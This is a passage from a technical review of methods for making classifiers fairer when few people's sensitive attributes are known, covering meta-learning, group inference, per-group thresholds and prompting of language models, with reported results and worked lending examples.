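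Zhao and colleagues used two of the benchmarks that Galan-Cuenca and colleagues criticise. The tabular experiments have a similar weakness, because every state in the crime data has the same columns, defines the outcome the same way and records race the same way. A bank preparing a loan model on another lender's data would rarely find that the two datasets match this closely. However, Galan-Cuenca and colleagues measured only accuracy, so we don't know whether a change of data source harms fairness as much as it harms accuracy.

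None of the comparisons on real data directly tests the "only if" claim. Testing it would require fine-tuning an ordinary base model, trained only for accuracy, with a fairness penalty on the same ten examples. Slack and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used a fairness penalty from the start in their pre-trained baselines. Their results support preparation in general, but don't show how badly an unprepared model would do.

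### The labels for the earlier tasks

Meta-learning reduces the number of sensitive labels that a new task needs by using many more in earlier tasks. Slack and colleagues trained on 25 states, which supplied at least 500 labelled communities. Wang and colleagues adapted their model with ten bank customers after training it on 40 of the 50 subsets of a data set with 41,188 people. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that they had many related tasks and that there may be only a few in practice, a case they leave to future work.

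Preparing a model in advance suits an organisation that already has sensitive-attribute labels in many places and wants to expand to another. A mortgage lender in 25 states, which has to record its applicants' race, could prepare a model for its 26th. The firm with the hair-colour network could invent related tasks from its own photographs, such as recognising a smile or a beard, but each task would need the sex of the people pictured, which the firm knows for only fifty of them. It would have to find other photographs labelled by sex, and it could use those to correct the network directly.

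Fair-MAML also trains a new model from random weights, so it does not repair a finished one. A developer could start the meta-training from the base model's weights instead, but would still need the related tasks.

FEAST also needs the records of people from earlier tasks when it adapts to a new one. If the attribute were race, Article 4a's rules on transfer and deletion would let a developer send a client the weights of a Fair-MAML model, but not FEAST's auxiliary sets.

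### Synthetic tasks

Training on synthetic tasks avoids the need to collect labels for related real ones. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train FairTFM, a tabular foundation model. Such a model receives a table of labelled rows, called the context, and predicts the labels of new rows without changing its weights. They trained FairTFM on 300,000 synthetic tables and treated a randomly chosen column in each as the sensitive attribute, so the training used no real person's sex or race.

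The network has two outputs, one for the label and one for the sensitive attribute. The attribute output learns to predict the attribute, but training reverses its gradient before it reaches the rest of the network, so the shared features become less informative about the attribute. A weight λ sets the strength of this effect. A user marks one column of the context as sensitive, and the model does not need that attribute for the people whose labels it predicts.

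Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM on 120 tasks from American census surveys, one for each combination of five outcomes, three sensitive attributes and eight states. The table gives averages over these tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, a leading model with no fairness training | 0.770 | 0.121 | 0.145 |
| Logistic regression | 0.728 | 0.107 | 0.134 |
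| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 0.729 | 0.077 | 0.098 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 0.688 | 0.059 | 0.072 |

With λ = 0.7, FairTFM was as accurate as logistic regression, and its fairness gaps were more than a quarter smaller. It was four percentage points less accurate than TabPFNv2.5, perhaps partly because it is a much simpler network. Results were similar on twelve tasks from other sources. Classical models trained with a fairness constraint for a single task sometimes did better, especially on equalized odds with age as the sensitive attribute.

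FairTFM shows that preparation for fairness does not require real related tasks with sensitive labels. But it replaces the base model instead of correcting it, and Kenfack and colleagues tested it with a context of 80% of each data set, or roughly 2,800 to 9,600 people whose sensitive attribute was known. The synthetic training tables had only 150 rows each, so a small context would at least resemble them, but the paper reports no results for a context of ten or fifty people.

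## Inferring everyone else's group from the labelled few

Most of the methods so far compute the fairness correction only from people whose sensitive attribute is known. If a firm knows the sex of fifty people and has photographs of 20,000 others, the correction leaves out nearly all its data. The firm could instead train a second model, a group classifier, to predict sex from a photograph, then use its predictions to fill in the missing values and run a fairness method on everyone. Meta already predicts race from zip codes and census data to measure fairness, and Twitter has taken a similar approach, according to *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022).

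### Confidence-based group labelling

A group classifier trained on few people will often be wrong. Jung and colleagues designed confidence-based group labelling (CGL) to limit the damage:

1. Split the people with known groups into a training part (80%) and a validation part (20%).
2. Train the group classifier on the training part. It gives each person a probability for each group, and the highest of these is its confidence.
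3. On the validation part, find the confidence threshold τ that best separates correct predictions from wrong ones.
4. Give each unlabelled person the predicted group if the confidence is above τ. Otherwise draw a group at random, in proportion to the groups' shares of the person's class.
5. Train a classifier on everyone, using any fair-training method.

With a threshold of 0, the method accepts every predicted group, which is ordinary pseudo-labelling, and with a threshold of 1 it assigns every inferred group at random. Jung and colleagues train a new classifier on the inferred groups in step 5. They did not test using the groups to fine-tune a base model or refit its last layer, which a developer could also do.

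### Why a random group can do less harm than a guess

The random draws make the inferred groups slightly less accurate. On UTKFace, with known groups for 10% of the images, their accuracy fell from 77.7% to 75.2%. But a fairness method uses the groups to compute a gap, which a wrong guess can distort more than a random group does.

Consider a class with equal numbers of men and women. Accepting someone known to be a man moves the gap one unit towards men, and accepting someone known to be a woman moves it one unit towards women. Accepting someone who is a man with probability p should move it 2p − 1 units towards men on average, which is 0.2 for p = 0.6. A group classifier that labels this person a man gives them an influence of 1, which is off by 0.8. Assigning their group at random gives them an average influence of 0, which is off by only 0.2. The classifier's label is more accurate than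 random assignment when p exceeds 0.75. In general, if the person's more likely group makes up a share q of the class, this threshold is (1 + q)/2.

Jung and colleagues also prove that assigning random groups to some people has the same effect as leaving them out of the fairness constraint. On average, the people randomly assigned to each group have the same acceptance rate, so they do not contribute to the difference between the groups. Their data still helps the classifier learn its main task.

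The proofs assume that the group classifier's probabilities are correct, but classifiers are often overconfident, and more than 65% of the predictions on UTKFace had a confidence above 0.9. The proofs also cover only one person's influence at a time, while errors on different people may cancel out. Jung and colleagues therefore tested replacing only the wrong predictions with random groups, which requires knowing the true groups. This gave fairer models than pseudo-labelling, and CGL did about as well as this test method.

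### Results by share of labelled data

The main experiment used UTKFace to predict which of three age bands a person belongs to, and compared accuracy across four ethnic groups. The fair-training method, MFD, penalises differences between the groups' features. The table gives the largest accuracy gap between two groups in any age band, in percentage points, averaged over four runs. The gap was 39.0 with ordinary training and 24.0 with MFD when every person's group was known.

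| Images with known group | Only those images used | Other groups random | Pseudo-labels | CGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26.3 | 25.5 | 25.8 | 24.5 |
| 50% | 26.8 | 29.3 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| 25% | 32.5 | 36.5 | 32.8 | 26.3 |
| 10% | 36.0 | 37.3 | 35.8 | 27.3 |

When 10% of the images (about 2,000) had group labels, CGL kept more than three quarters of the improvement that full labelling gave, while pseudo-labels kept less than a quarter. CGL's accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 73.9% for training on the group-labelled images alone.

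CGL had its largest advantage over pseudo-labels when used with MFD. With the two other fair-training methods, Jung and colleagues found that CGL's gap at 10% was only 1.0 and 2.5 points smaller than that of pseudo-labels, about the size of the variation between runs. Random groups also added little on CelebA's blond-hair task. When sex was known for 1% of the images (at most 2,000), MFD's gap was 11.4 points with pseudo-labels and 10.8 with CGL, compared with 8.3 when everyone's sex was known.

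On COMPAS, with groups known for only a tenth of the data (at most 500 defendants), CGL had a gap of 13.6 points, nearly twice the 7.2 with full labels. Training on the labelled tenth alone also gave a gap of 7.2, but accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 63.6% for CGL.

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the group classifier becomes unreliable when labels are scarce. Its accuracy on UTKFace was 87.9% with 80% of the groups known, 82.8% with 25%, and under 80% with 10%. They warn that CGL may then do no better than pseudo-labelling, especially with fair-training methods that are sensitive to wrong group labels. On COMPAS, with a quarter of the groups known, one such method had a gap of 18.0 points with CGL and 14.0 with pseudo-labels. They also expect problems if the labelled people differ from the rest, as volunteers in an optional survey may.

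Group inference also lets a developer add data from another dataset. Jung and colleagues trained a group classifier on all of UTKFace and used it to label 73,377 photographs from FairFace. Adding these reduced MFD's gap from 25.0 to 19.5. However, ordinary training on the same enlarged set, without any fairness method, gave a gap of 24.0, so the extra photographs helped even without the inferred groups.

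### Correcting only the people a detector flags

CGL uses inferred groups only during training. *FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) also uses them when the model makes decisions. Its bias detector is a small network that takes features from a middle layer of the model and estimates the probability that a sample belongs to the minority group. If this probability is above a threshold, the model switches on a low-rank adapter for that sample. The adapter is trained to move the features of minority samples towards the average for majority samples of the same class, and away from the average for another class.

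In the variant for partial labels, the detector learns from the labelled subset. Zhou and colleagues varied the size of this subset on CelebA. The equalized odds gap in the table is the average of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate, and all figures are percentages.

| Known attributes | Minority samples flagged | Majority samples flagged | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
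|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no correction | – | – | 95.7 | 77.7 | 10.2 |
| None, outliers flagged | 74.2 | 7.7 | 95.8 | 81.9 | 7.5 |
| 163 (0.1%) | 76.0 | 7.0 | 95.7 | 81.9 | 7.3 |
| 813 (0.5%) | 86.7 | 7.7 | 95.7 | 83.5 | 7.0 |
| 1,627 (1%) | 89.5 | 8.0 | 95.7 | 84.7 | 6.5 |
| 16,269 (10%) | 93.9 | 7.0 | 95.8 | 85.5 | 6.4 |
| 162,688 (100%) | 95.8 | 4.1 | 95.9 | 86.0 | 5.9 |

With 163 attribute labels, FairNet achieved half the gain in worst-group accuracy that it achieved with the full set. A version with no attribute labels did equally well, so this result is not strong evidence for few-label correction. That version trains its detector to flag samples with unusual features, on the assumption that minority samples often have them. The labels made a clear difference only when there were 813 or more.

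The task also reverses the usual roles by having the model predict whether someone is male, with blond hair as the "sensitive" attribute, so the results are not comparable with the earlier ones on CelebA. It is unclear which group is the worst. The paper defines worst-group accuracy over two groups, blond and not blond, but a much smaller group, such as blond men, would fit the figures better. Blond people make up about 13% of the test images, so an eight-point gain for them should raise overall accuracy by about a point unless accuracy falls for everyone else, and it rose by only 0.2 points.

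Zhou and colleagues derive a condition for the correction not to lower overall accuracy. If p is the minority's share of the population, the detector must satisfy

TPR/FPR ≥ [(1 − p)/p] × (majority's loss / minority's gain)

where TPR and FPR are the shares of minority and majority samples that it flags, and the loss and gain are the changes in accuracy if the adapter were always on. Suppose the majority would lose 2 points and the minority would gain 10. For a minority of 15%, the ratio of TPR to FPR must be at least 1.1, which is easy to achieve. For a minority of 1%, it must be at least 19.8. The detector trained on 163 labels has a ratio of 10.9 and would fail, while the one trained on all the labels has a ratio of 23.7 and would pass. The formula also assumes that the flagged members of each group respond to the adapter as the group does on average.

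FairNet infers each person's group when it makes a decision and treats flagged people differently, so a lender that is not allowed to consider race or sex could hardly use it.

### Labels from a related population

A developer with no group labels for the people of interest may be able to infer them using labels from a similar population. *Fair Classification via Domain Adaptation* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this called FairDA. In one experiment, FairDA used the known sex of 881 COMPAS defendants under 24 to infer the sex of 4,397 older ones. One adversary pushes the group classifier towards features that look the same in both populations. A second removes information about the inferred sex from the features used to predict reoffending.

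The parity gap among the older defendants fell from 0.128 to 0.050 and the equal opportunity gap from 0.137 to 0.042, while accuracy fell from 67.7% to 66.1%. Without the first adversary, the gaps were 0.062 and 0.077. With race as the attribute, the parity gap fell from 0.141 to 0.085, but accuracy dropped by more than six points.

Liang and colleagues prove that FairDA can achieve demographic parity under certain assumptions. The features must relate to the group in the same way in both populations, and the errors in the inferred groups must be unrelated to the features used for the main prediction. The second assumption is doubtful because the model that infers the group and the model that makes the main prediction use the same records. The related populations came from the same data sets as the targets and supplied between 11,010 and 121,560 labelled samples.

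### How wrong groups change the measured gap

The bank from the first section shows what errors in inferred groups can do. It accepts 54 of the 60 men and 12 of the 20 women who would repay, so the true equal opportunity gap is 0.30. Suppose it doesn't know anyone's sex, and a group classifier infers it with 81% accuracy:

| | Inferred man | Inferred woman |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 50 | 10 |
| Woman | 5 | 15 |

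The measured gap depends on whom the classifier gets wrong, even though the four counts stay the same.

| People in the wrong group | Acceptance rate, inferred men | Acceptance rate, inferred women | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 accepted and 2 refused women, 9 accepted men and 1 refused man | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| 5 accepted women, 4 accepted and 6 refused men | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 5 refused women, 10 accepted men | 0.80 | 0.88 | −0.08 |

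In the first row, the errors are unrelated to the bank's decisions, because misclassified women are accepted at the same rate as other women, and misclassified men at the same rate as other men. Mixing the groups then brings their rates closer together. In the second row, the women misclassified as men were accepted, while the men misclassified as women were mostly refused. This could happen if the bank's model and the group classifier both relied on a person's trade. These errors nearly double the apparent gap. In the third row, women appear to have the advantage.

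Zhu and colleagues found that inferring race from names on COMPAS led to serious underestimates of the fairness gap. Some models had a measured gap of 0.02 and a true gap above 0.10. Random forests also appeared fairer than decision trees when they were actually less fair.

### When the errors can be corrected

If the errors are unrelated to the decisions, the measured gap equals the true gap times a factor. This factor is the share of men among inferred men minus the share of men among inferred women. For the bank, it is 50/55 − 10/25 = 0.51, and dividing the measured gap of 0.153 by 0.51 recovers the true gap of 0.30. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) derives an equivalent formula and shows that the factor never exceeds 1, so inferred groups never make a model look less fair than it is when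 the errors are unrelated to the decisions.

Estimating the factor requires some people whose true group and class are both known, and the labelled few can serve this purpose. Awasthi and colleagues tested this on English and German footballers. One model used age and skill rating to predict whether a player earned more than the median wage, and another inferred nationality from the player's name. The true gap averaged 0.14. Estimates based on the uncorrected inferred nationalities were off by 0.083 on average, and direct measurements on 100 labelled players were off by 0.084. Using the same 100 players to correct the first estimate reduced its error to 0.054. However, they had trained the group classifier on another 1,500 players of known nationality.

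The correction failed on the Adult data, where the group classifier inferred sex from features that the income model also used. The uncorrected estimate was more accurate there, even when the correction used up to 1,000 labelled people. In the bank's second case, the same problem produces an impossible gap of 1.1 (0.56 divided by 0.51). Awasthi and colleagues got accurate estimates on Adult only by using a more general formula and carefully choosing whom to label.

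A group classifier's accuracy is also a poor guide to how well it measures the gap. Seven sex classifiers on Adult had accuracies between 82.7% and 84.5%, but their estimates of the gap ranged from 0.10 to 0.20, compared with a true gap of 0.115.

Zhu and colleagues estimate the errors without any true labels by comparing three group classifiers ("proxies"). If the groups are equally large and each proxy is independently right 80% of the time, all three agree on 52% of people (0.8³ + 0.2³). If each is right only 60% of the time, they agree on 28%. The proxies' accuracy can therefore be inferred from the pattern of agreement, provided that they do better than chance and make their errors independently.

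Independent errors are hard to achieve, because three models that infer race from names are likely to misclassify the same names. The method still helped on COMPAS, where three such models had an average accuracy of 69%. Depending on the classifier tested, the uncorrected estimate of the parity gap was off by 41% to 51% of the true value, and the better of two corrected estimates was off by 11% to 31%.

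Correcting the fairness measurement can also help make the classifier fairer. Zhu and colleagues trained a smile classifier on CelebA with a parity constraint. Its test gap was 0.058 when they used noisy inferred sexes directly, between 0.015 and 0.045 with the correction, and 0.021 with true sexes. They simulated two of the three proxies in this experiment.

The firm with fifty labelled people would therefore do better to start from an existing sex classifier than to train one on forty people and choose its threshold on ten. It could use the fifty to measure the classifier's error rate for each sex. But with 25 people of each sex, a measured rate of 20% has a standard error of eight percentage points, so any correction based on it would be rough.

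### Objections to guessing people's groups

An existing classifier used to infer people's groups may fail on the people the correction is meant to help. Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Without Labels*, tested a publicly available sex classifier on mostly East Asian faces, half of them women. It correctly classified 97.9% of the men and 48.6% of the women. If its labels were used for these people, about a third of those labelled men would be women, and a method meant to protect women would miss about half of the women.

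Training the classifier further on its own confident predictions did little to fix this. When Dong and colleagues used those predictions as labels for unlabelled photographs, accuracy on women rose only to 54.1%. Using equal numbers of predicted men and women raised accuracy on women to 77.3% but lowered accuracy on men to 82.4%. This balancing made the classifier less accurate when all the unlabelled photographs were of East Asian women, because half the labels then had to be wrong.

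The measured gap can be more accurate when a group classifier's errors fall unevenly across groups. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and errors are unrelated to decisions. By Awasthi and colleagues' formula, a classifier that is wrong about 20% of each sex shrinks the measured gap to 60% of its true size, while one that is right about every man and wrong about 40% of women shrinks it only to 71%. A developer who cares only about measurement would choose the second, although all the people it misclassifies are women.

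Awasthi and colleagues warn that misgendering can cause a person substantial harm, and that others may later repurpose a model built for an internal audit. They still defend inference as a first step, because early evidence of bias can help win resources for a more careful evaluation.

Inferring race also overrides the choice of people who declined to give it. If the law treats inferred race as data about race, a firm that infers it for 20,000 people has increased its legal burden instead of avoiding it.

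Zhu and colleagues respond to the privacy objection by recommending deliberately inaccurate proxies. In one test, they flipped each inferred sex with a probability of 40%, which reduced the proxy's accuracy to 58%. Someone the proxy had classed as a woman was then only 1.5 times as likely to be recorded as a woman as someone it had classed as a man. The uncorrected parity gap was off by 78%, and the two corrected versions were off by 9% and 20%. But the added noise protects only the stored guesses, because anyone who has the proxy can run it again without the noise.

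## Group thresholds and prompts in place of fine-tuning

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and adjust only how its scores become decisions. The argument for this is that an accurate model's scores already contain the information needed for a fair decision, so a few labels are better used to set one or two numbers per group than to tune thousands of weights.

### A separate threshold for each group

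*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets out the standard method. The new decision rule may depend only on a person's score, group and, if necessary, a random draw. To fit it, a developer needs the scores, groups and true classes of a sample of people, but not their other data or the model's weights.

Each threshold gives a group one false positive rate and one true positive rate. Plotting this pair for every threshold gives the group's ROC curve. Equal opportunity requires thresholds at which the groups' true positive rates match. Equalized odds also requires their false positive rates to match, so both groups must be at the same point on the plot. If the curves don't meet at a point with acceptable error rates, the developer can choose randomly between two thresholds for each person in a group. Adjusting the probability of each threshold moves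 the group to any point on the straight line between the two thresholds' points on its curve.

Suppose the bank from the first section gives each applicant one of four scores and accepts those with at least 0.6.

| Score | Men who would repay | Men who would default | Women who would repay | Women who would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
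| 0.2 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 23 |

As before, the true positive rate is 0.90 for men and 0.60 for women. Lowering the women's threshold to 0.4 would raise their rate to 1.00, above the men's. The bank can instead give each woman who scores 0.4 a ¾ chance of acceptance. On average, this adds 6 women who would repay and 3 who would default, for totals of 18 out of 20 and 6 out of 30. Women then have the same true and false positive rates as men, 0.90 and 0.20, so equalized odds holds. Accuracy also rises from 83% to 85%, because two-thirds of the women who score 0.4 would repay.

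The bank needs a coin toss for equal opportunity only because it has so few distinct scores. Hardt and colleagues show that with continuous scores, one fixed threshold per group is enough. Equalized odds may require randomization even then, because both the true positive rate and the false positive rate must match across groups.

The example also works well because the score separates good and bad risks about as well among women as among men. Suppose the number of women who scored 0.4 and would default were 16 instead of 4. Equal opportunity would then require accepting 15 of the 30 women who would default, and accuracy would fall to 79%. The most accurate way to satisfy equalized odds would be to give men the women's old rates of 0.60 and 0.10, with an accuracy of 74%. In general, the group whose members the model ranks least accurately limits how well an equalized odds rule can perform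 for any group. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it gives the developer a reason to collect better data on that group.

### What thresholds can and cannot repair

The bank fitted two numbers for women, a threshold and a probability, and left the men's threshold unchanged. Refitting the last layer of a ResNet-50 means fitting 2,048 weights, so adjusting thresholds leaves much less room to overfit a small sample.

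Group thresholds can fix a model that a last-layer refit cannot. In an earlier example, the network passed only one number to its last layer, core + 2 × proxy, so the positive class scored 3 and −1 and the negative class scored 1 and −3. No single threshold separates the classes. But the scores of 3 and 1 belong to one group and those of −1 and −3 to the other, so a threshold of 2 for the first group and −2 for the second classifies everyone correctly. This works because the proxy shifts every score in a group by the same amount, and a separate threshold for each group cancels that shift.

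Most real proxies for a sensitive attribute, such as make-up or a person's trade, vary within a group, so they distort how the model ranks people in that group. No threshold can change that ranking. Whether to leave the model's weights unchanged therefore depends on how well the base model ranks people within each group.

### Eleven thousand models

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) provides the strongest evidence for thresholds. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six tabular data sets and compared thresholds with methods that alter the training data or the training procedure.

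Cruz and Hardt argue that two problems distorted earlier comparisons of fairness methods. The methods often started from different base models, so one could look better only because its underlying scores were more accurate. Researchers also tended to use post-processing to eliminate the gap between groups entirely, while other methods left a small gap and kept more of their accuracy. Cruz and Hardt addressed the second problem by computing the best thresholds for any permitted gap. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of 0.05 removed the need for randomization.

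For the first problem they introduced "unprocessing", which is roughly post-processing in reverse. They take a model trained to be fair and choose the group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This shows how good its scores are, so they can compare it with other models on equal terms.

The main experiments used American census surveys, with tasks such as predicting income or employment and race as the sensitive attribute. The procedure for each task was:

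1. Train 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings of each. Some combinations have no fairness method.
2. Unprocess every model on the validation data and pick the most accurate.
3. Fit group thresholds to that one model for every permitted equalized odds gap, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

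On all five tasks, the single model with group thresholds matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. This held with both two and four racial groups. The thresholds took little compute to fit, whereas one of the best rival methods took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

On three of the five tasks, the winning model had been trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt reason that the method must have helped by producing more accurate scores, perhaps because it used more computing time. But it also used the race of everyone in the training set, which a developer with few labels does not have. Only on the other two tasks, income and public health insurance, did thresholds win with a model trained without any fairness method.

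The experiments also fitted the thresholds on far more labels than a few-label correction would use. The validation data was a fifth of each data set, or roughly 120,000 to 460,000 people in the main experiments. The other methods used even more labels, and none of them briefly fine-tuned an already trained model. The study therefore shows that thresholds are hard to beat when labels are plentiful, but it does not test whether fifty labels are better used to set thresholds or to fine-tune weights.

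### The conflict with the 2020 result

Savani and colleagues found in 2020 that fine-tuning beat post-processing, including equalized odds post-processing. Both problems that Cruz and Hardt describe could have contributed to this result. On one CelebA task, adversarial fine-tuning made the classifier much more accurate as well as fairer, and unprocessing would have separated the two effects. Fine-tuning could also stop just under the permitted bias of 0.05, while the post-processing methods lost accuracy by removing the remaining bias, which the scoring rule did not penalize.

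The kind of data may matter as much. Hardt and colleagues prove that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, the best thresholds give a nearly optimal fair classifier. Cruz and Hardt think this explains their results, because boosted decision trees, the most accurate models in all five tasks, probably produce close to the best possible scores on census tables. They did not test images or text, and they acknowledge that others have constructed cases where post-processing is far from optimal. An image network that relies on make-up to recognise blond hair is unlikely to have near-optimal scores, so fine-tuning has more room to improve it. This would explain why the two findings differ, but Cruz and Hardt did not rerun the 2020 methods to check.

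### How many people the thresholds need

Hardt and colleagues deliberately ignored sampling error and treated the groups' rates as known. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, worked out a guarantee for finite samples, for demographic parity. Their algorithm chooses the acceptance rates for each group that add the fewest expected errors while differing by no more than a tolerance α. With continuous scores, the parity gap on new people is then at most

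α + O(√[(k + ln(mk/δ)) / n] + k/n)

where k is the number of classes, m is the number of groups, δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and n is the expected number of sampled people from the smallest group. Only the smallest group matters, so another thousand men do not improve the guarantee if the sample still has 25 women.

The O stands for an unstated constant. If it were 1, with two classes, two groups and a 5% chance of failure, 2,500 people in the smallest group would keep the gap within about 5 points of the tolerance. With 25 people, the margin would be 58 points, which guarantees almost nothing. The bound covers the worst case, so thresholds may do much better in practice. In experiments, Xian, Yin and Zhao could set the gap almost exactly when they had enough data, but a larger gap remained on a task with five racial groups and five income classes. They suspected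 the main cause was a shortage of data.

The labels that a developer needs depend on the fairness measure.

| Measure | Labels needed to fit the thresholds | People who contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Group | Everyone |
| Equal opportunity | Group and true class | Members of the positive class |
| Equalized odds | Group and true class | Everyone, split by class |
| Worst-group accuracy | Group and true class | Everyone, split by class |

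Demographic parity makes the best use of a small sample. The bank could fit parity thresholds on any applicants whose sex it knows, including those it refused. For equal opportunity, the firm with the hair-colour network could use only the blond people among its fifty. If none of them is a man, it has no basis for choosing the men's threshold.

Parity thresholds can still give inaccurate predictions if nobody checks the scores against true classes. Xian, Yin and Zhao guarantee low error only if the scores are calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 70% of the people in a group who score 0.7 belong to the positive class. The bank's scores are not calibrated, since two-thirds of the women who score 0.4 would repay. To recalibrate them, a developer needs class labels as well as group labels.

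The samples used to fit the thresholds should also come from people who were not in the model's training data, as in last-layer retraining. A network's predictions are often more confident on images it was trained on, so a threshold chosen on those images may be wrong for others.

### Needing the group at decision time

Unlike a fine-tuned model, group thresholds require the sensitive attribute of every new person. A firm that knows the sex of fifty people would have to find out the sex of everyone whose photograph it classifies later.

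Group thresholds may also be unlawful, especially in American lending, because they openly apply different cutoffs to people with the same score. The CFPB's 2026 rule removed disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a lender that adopted group thresholds could take on legal risk to fix a disparity the Act no longer penalises. In the European Union, Article 4a's duty to delete special-category data is easier to meet with a single round of fine-tuning than with thresholds that require each new applicant's race.

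*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) offers a version for when the group is unknown at decision time. A second model estimates the probability that a person belongs to each group, and the decision rule uses these probabilities in place of the group itself. For equalized odds, the second model must estimate a probability for every combination of group and true class. Nobody has to ask people for the attribute at decision time, but training the second model requires data from people whose attribute is known. If only fifty such people are available, much of the advantage of fitting one or two numbers disappears. As with FairNet, a lender could hardly use such estimates in its decisions.

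### Fitting thresholds to the wrong groups

A developer may know each new person's group but have only inferred groups for the people used to fit the correction. For yes-or-no decisions, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) prove in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* that, under two conditions, the correction cannot widen either equalized odds gap. First, among people of the same true class and group, errors in the inferred group must be unrelated to the model's decisions. Second, within each class, the two groups' rates of wrongly inferred membership must sum to at most 1, with each below 1.

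A sex classifier that misclassifies 40% of each sex still meets the second condition, but the first is harder to meet. The previous section gave three patterns of error for a sex classifier with 81% accuracy on the bank's applicants who would repay. Suppose the bank closes its measured equal opportunity gap by randomly accepting some refused applicants from whichever sex seems worse off, then applies this rule using people's true sex. The true gap was 0.30 before the correction.

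| Pattern of errors | Measured gap | Rule the bank adopts | True gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the bank's decisions | 0.15 | Accept 55% of refused women | 0.08 |
| Accepted women counted as men, mostly refused men as women | 0.56 | Accept all refused women | −0.10 |
| Refused women counted as men, accepted men as women | −0.08 | Accept 40% of refused men | 0.34 |

In the first row, the errors make the gap look half its real size, but the correction still removes most of the gap. In the last row, the bank helps the wrong group, which widens the gap.

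Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern also tested the method on 1,885 people in a survey of drug use. They inferred gender from two personality scores, which was wrong for 40% of people. They used a third of the data (about 630 people) to fit the correction. For amphetamine use, the false positive gap fell from 0.106 to 0.065 and the true positive gap from 0.085 to 0.076. For cannabis, the false positive gap grew from 0.052 to 0.073. It also grew when they used true gender, so errors in the inferred gender were not the only cause. The researchers attribute the increase to the limited sample. Even with correct labels, several hundred people may be too few when the original gap is small.

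In an experiment on the Adult data, changing the recorded group only for people the model had misclassified sharply widened the fairness gaps, even at moderate error rates. A developer who infers groups should therefore avoid a group classifier that relies on the same features as the main model.

### Language models with closed weights

Users who classify people with a commercial language model usually cannot see or change its weights directly, but they can describe each person in words, ask for a prediction and adjust the answer. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) develops a way to do this with few labels.

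On the Adult data, the method first prompts the model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It then prompts for the person's sex twice, once assuming that the income is above that amount and once assuming that it is not. The model's answer probabilities give four numbers, one for each combination of sex and income. The method uses a small sample of people with known sex and income to recalibrate these numbers and fit a fair decision rule. It does not require a new person's sex as input, but it estimates that person's sex at every decision, which raises the same legal problem.

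Xian, Wan and Zhao compared this with training fair classifiers on the 97 columns of the original data or on the internal features of two open language models, which have 4,096 and 8,192 dimensions. With fewer than 1,000 labelled people, the four numbers gave the best combinations of accuracy and fairness. With more people, the original columns did better, and with the most data the internal features did best. This supports the argument for fitting few numbers when labels are scarce, but four numbers leave out information that a classifier could use if it had a larger sample.

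Another test left out the questions about the sensitive attribute and used only the model's class predictions. Results were worse in nearly all cases. The exceptions included COMPAS, where the language model's answers revealed little about race.

### Fairness through the prompt

A user can also try to make a language model fairer by changing its prompt. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues tried adding instructions and examples. Telling the model to accept women and men at the same rate, for instance, helped some models but not others. They then had each model rewrite its own instruction over 100 rounds. On Adult, this raised the parity ratio (the lower acceptance rate divided by the higher) from 0.51 to 0.95 for Mixtral 8x7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.55 for Mistral 7B.

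Choosing the examples in the prompt worked more predictably. For each person, the prompt included similar people of the same sex, labelled with the model's earlier predictions. The researchers set the share of positive examples separately for women and men. Including more positive examples for women made the model accept more women. The method therefore acts much like a group threshold and, like one, requires knowing each person's sex.

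| Model and prompt, Adult data | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Equalized odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, default | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B, chosen examples | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B, default | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B, chosen examples | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, default | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, chosen examples | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. All three models came much closer to parity and lost at most three points of accuracy, but Llama moved further from equalized odds.

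Cherepanova and colleagues used only 50 labelled people to measure accuracy, but they selected the prompts by their parity on the test set, using the sex of everyone in it. The reported ratios are therefore likely to be too favourable, and the experiment does not show what a developer could achieve knowing the sex of only 50 people.

Larger models were also prompted to review their own predictions in batches of 40 and change some if acceptance rates differed too much between groups. Claude Sonnet's parity ratio on Adult rose from 0.50 to 0.98, and its accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.73. On a task about public health insurance, its parity ratio fell from 0.77 to 0.72.

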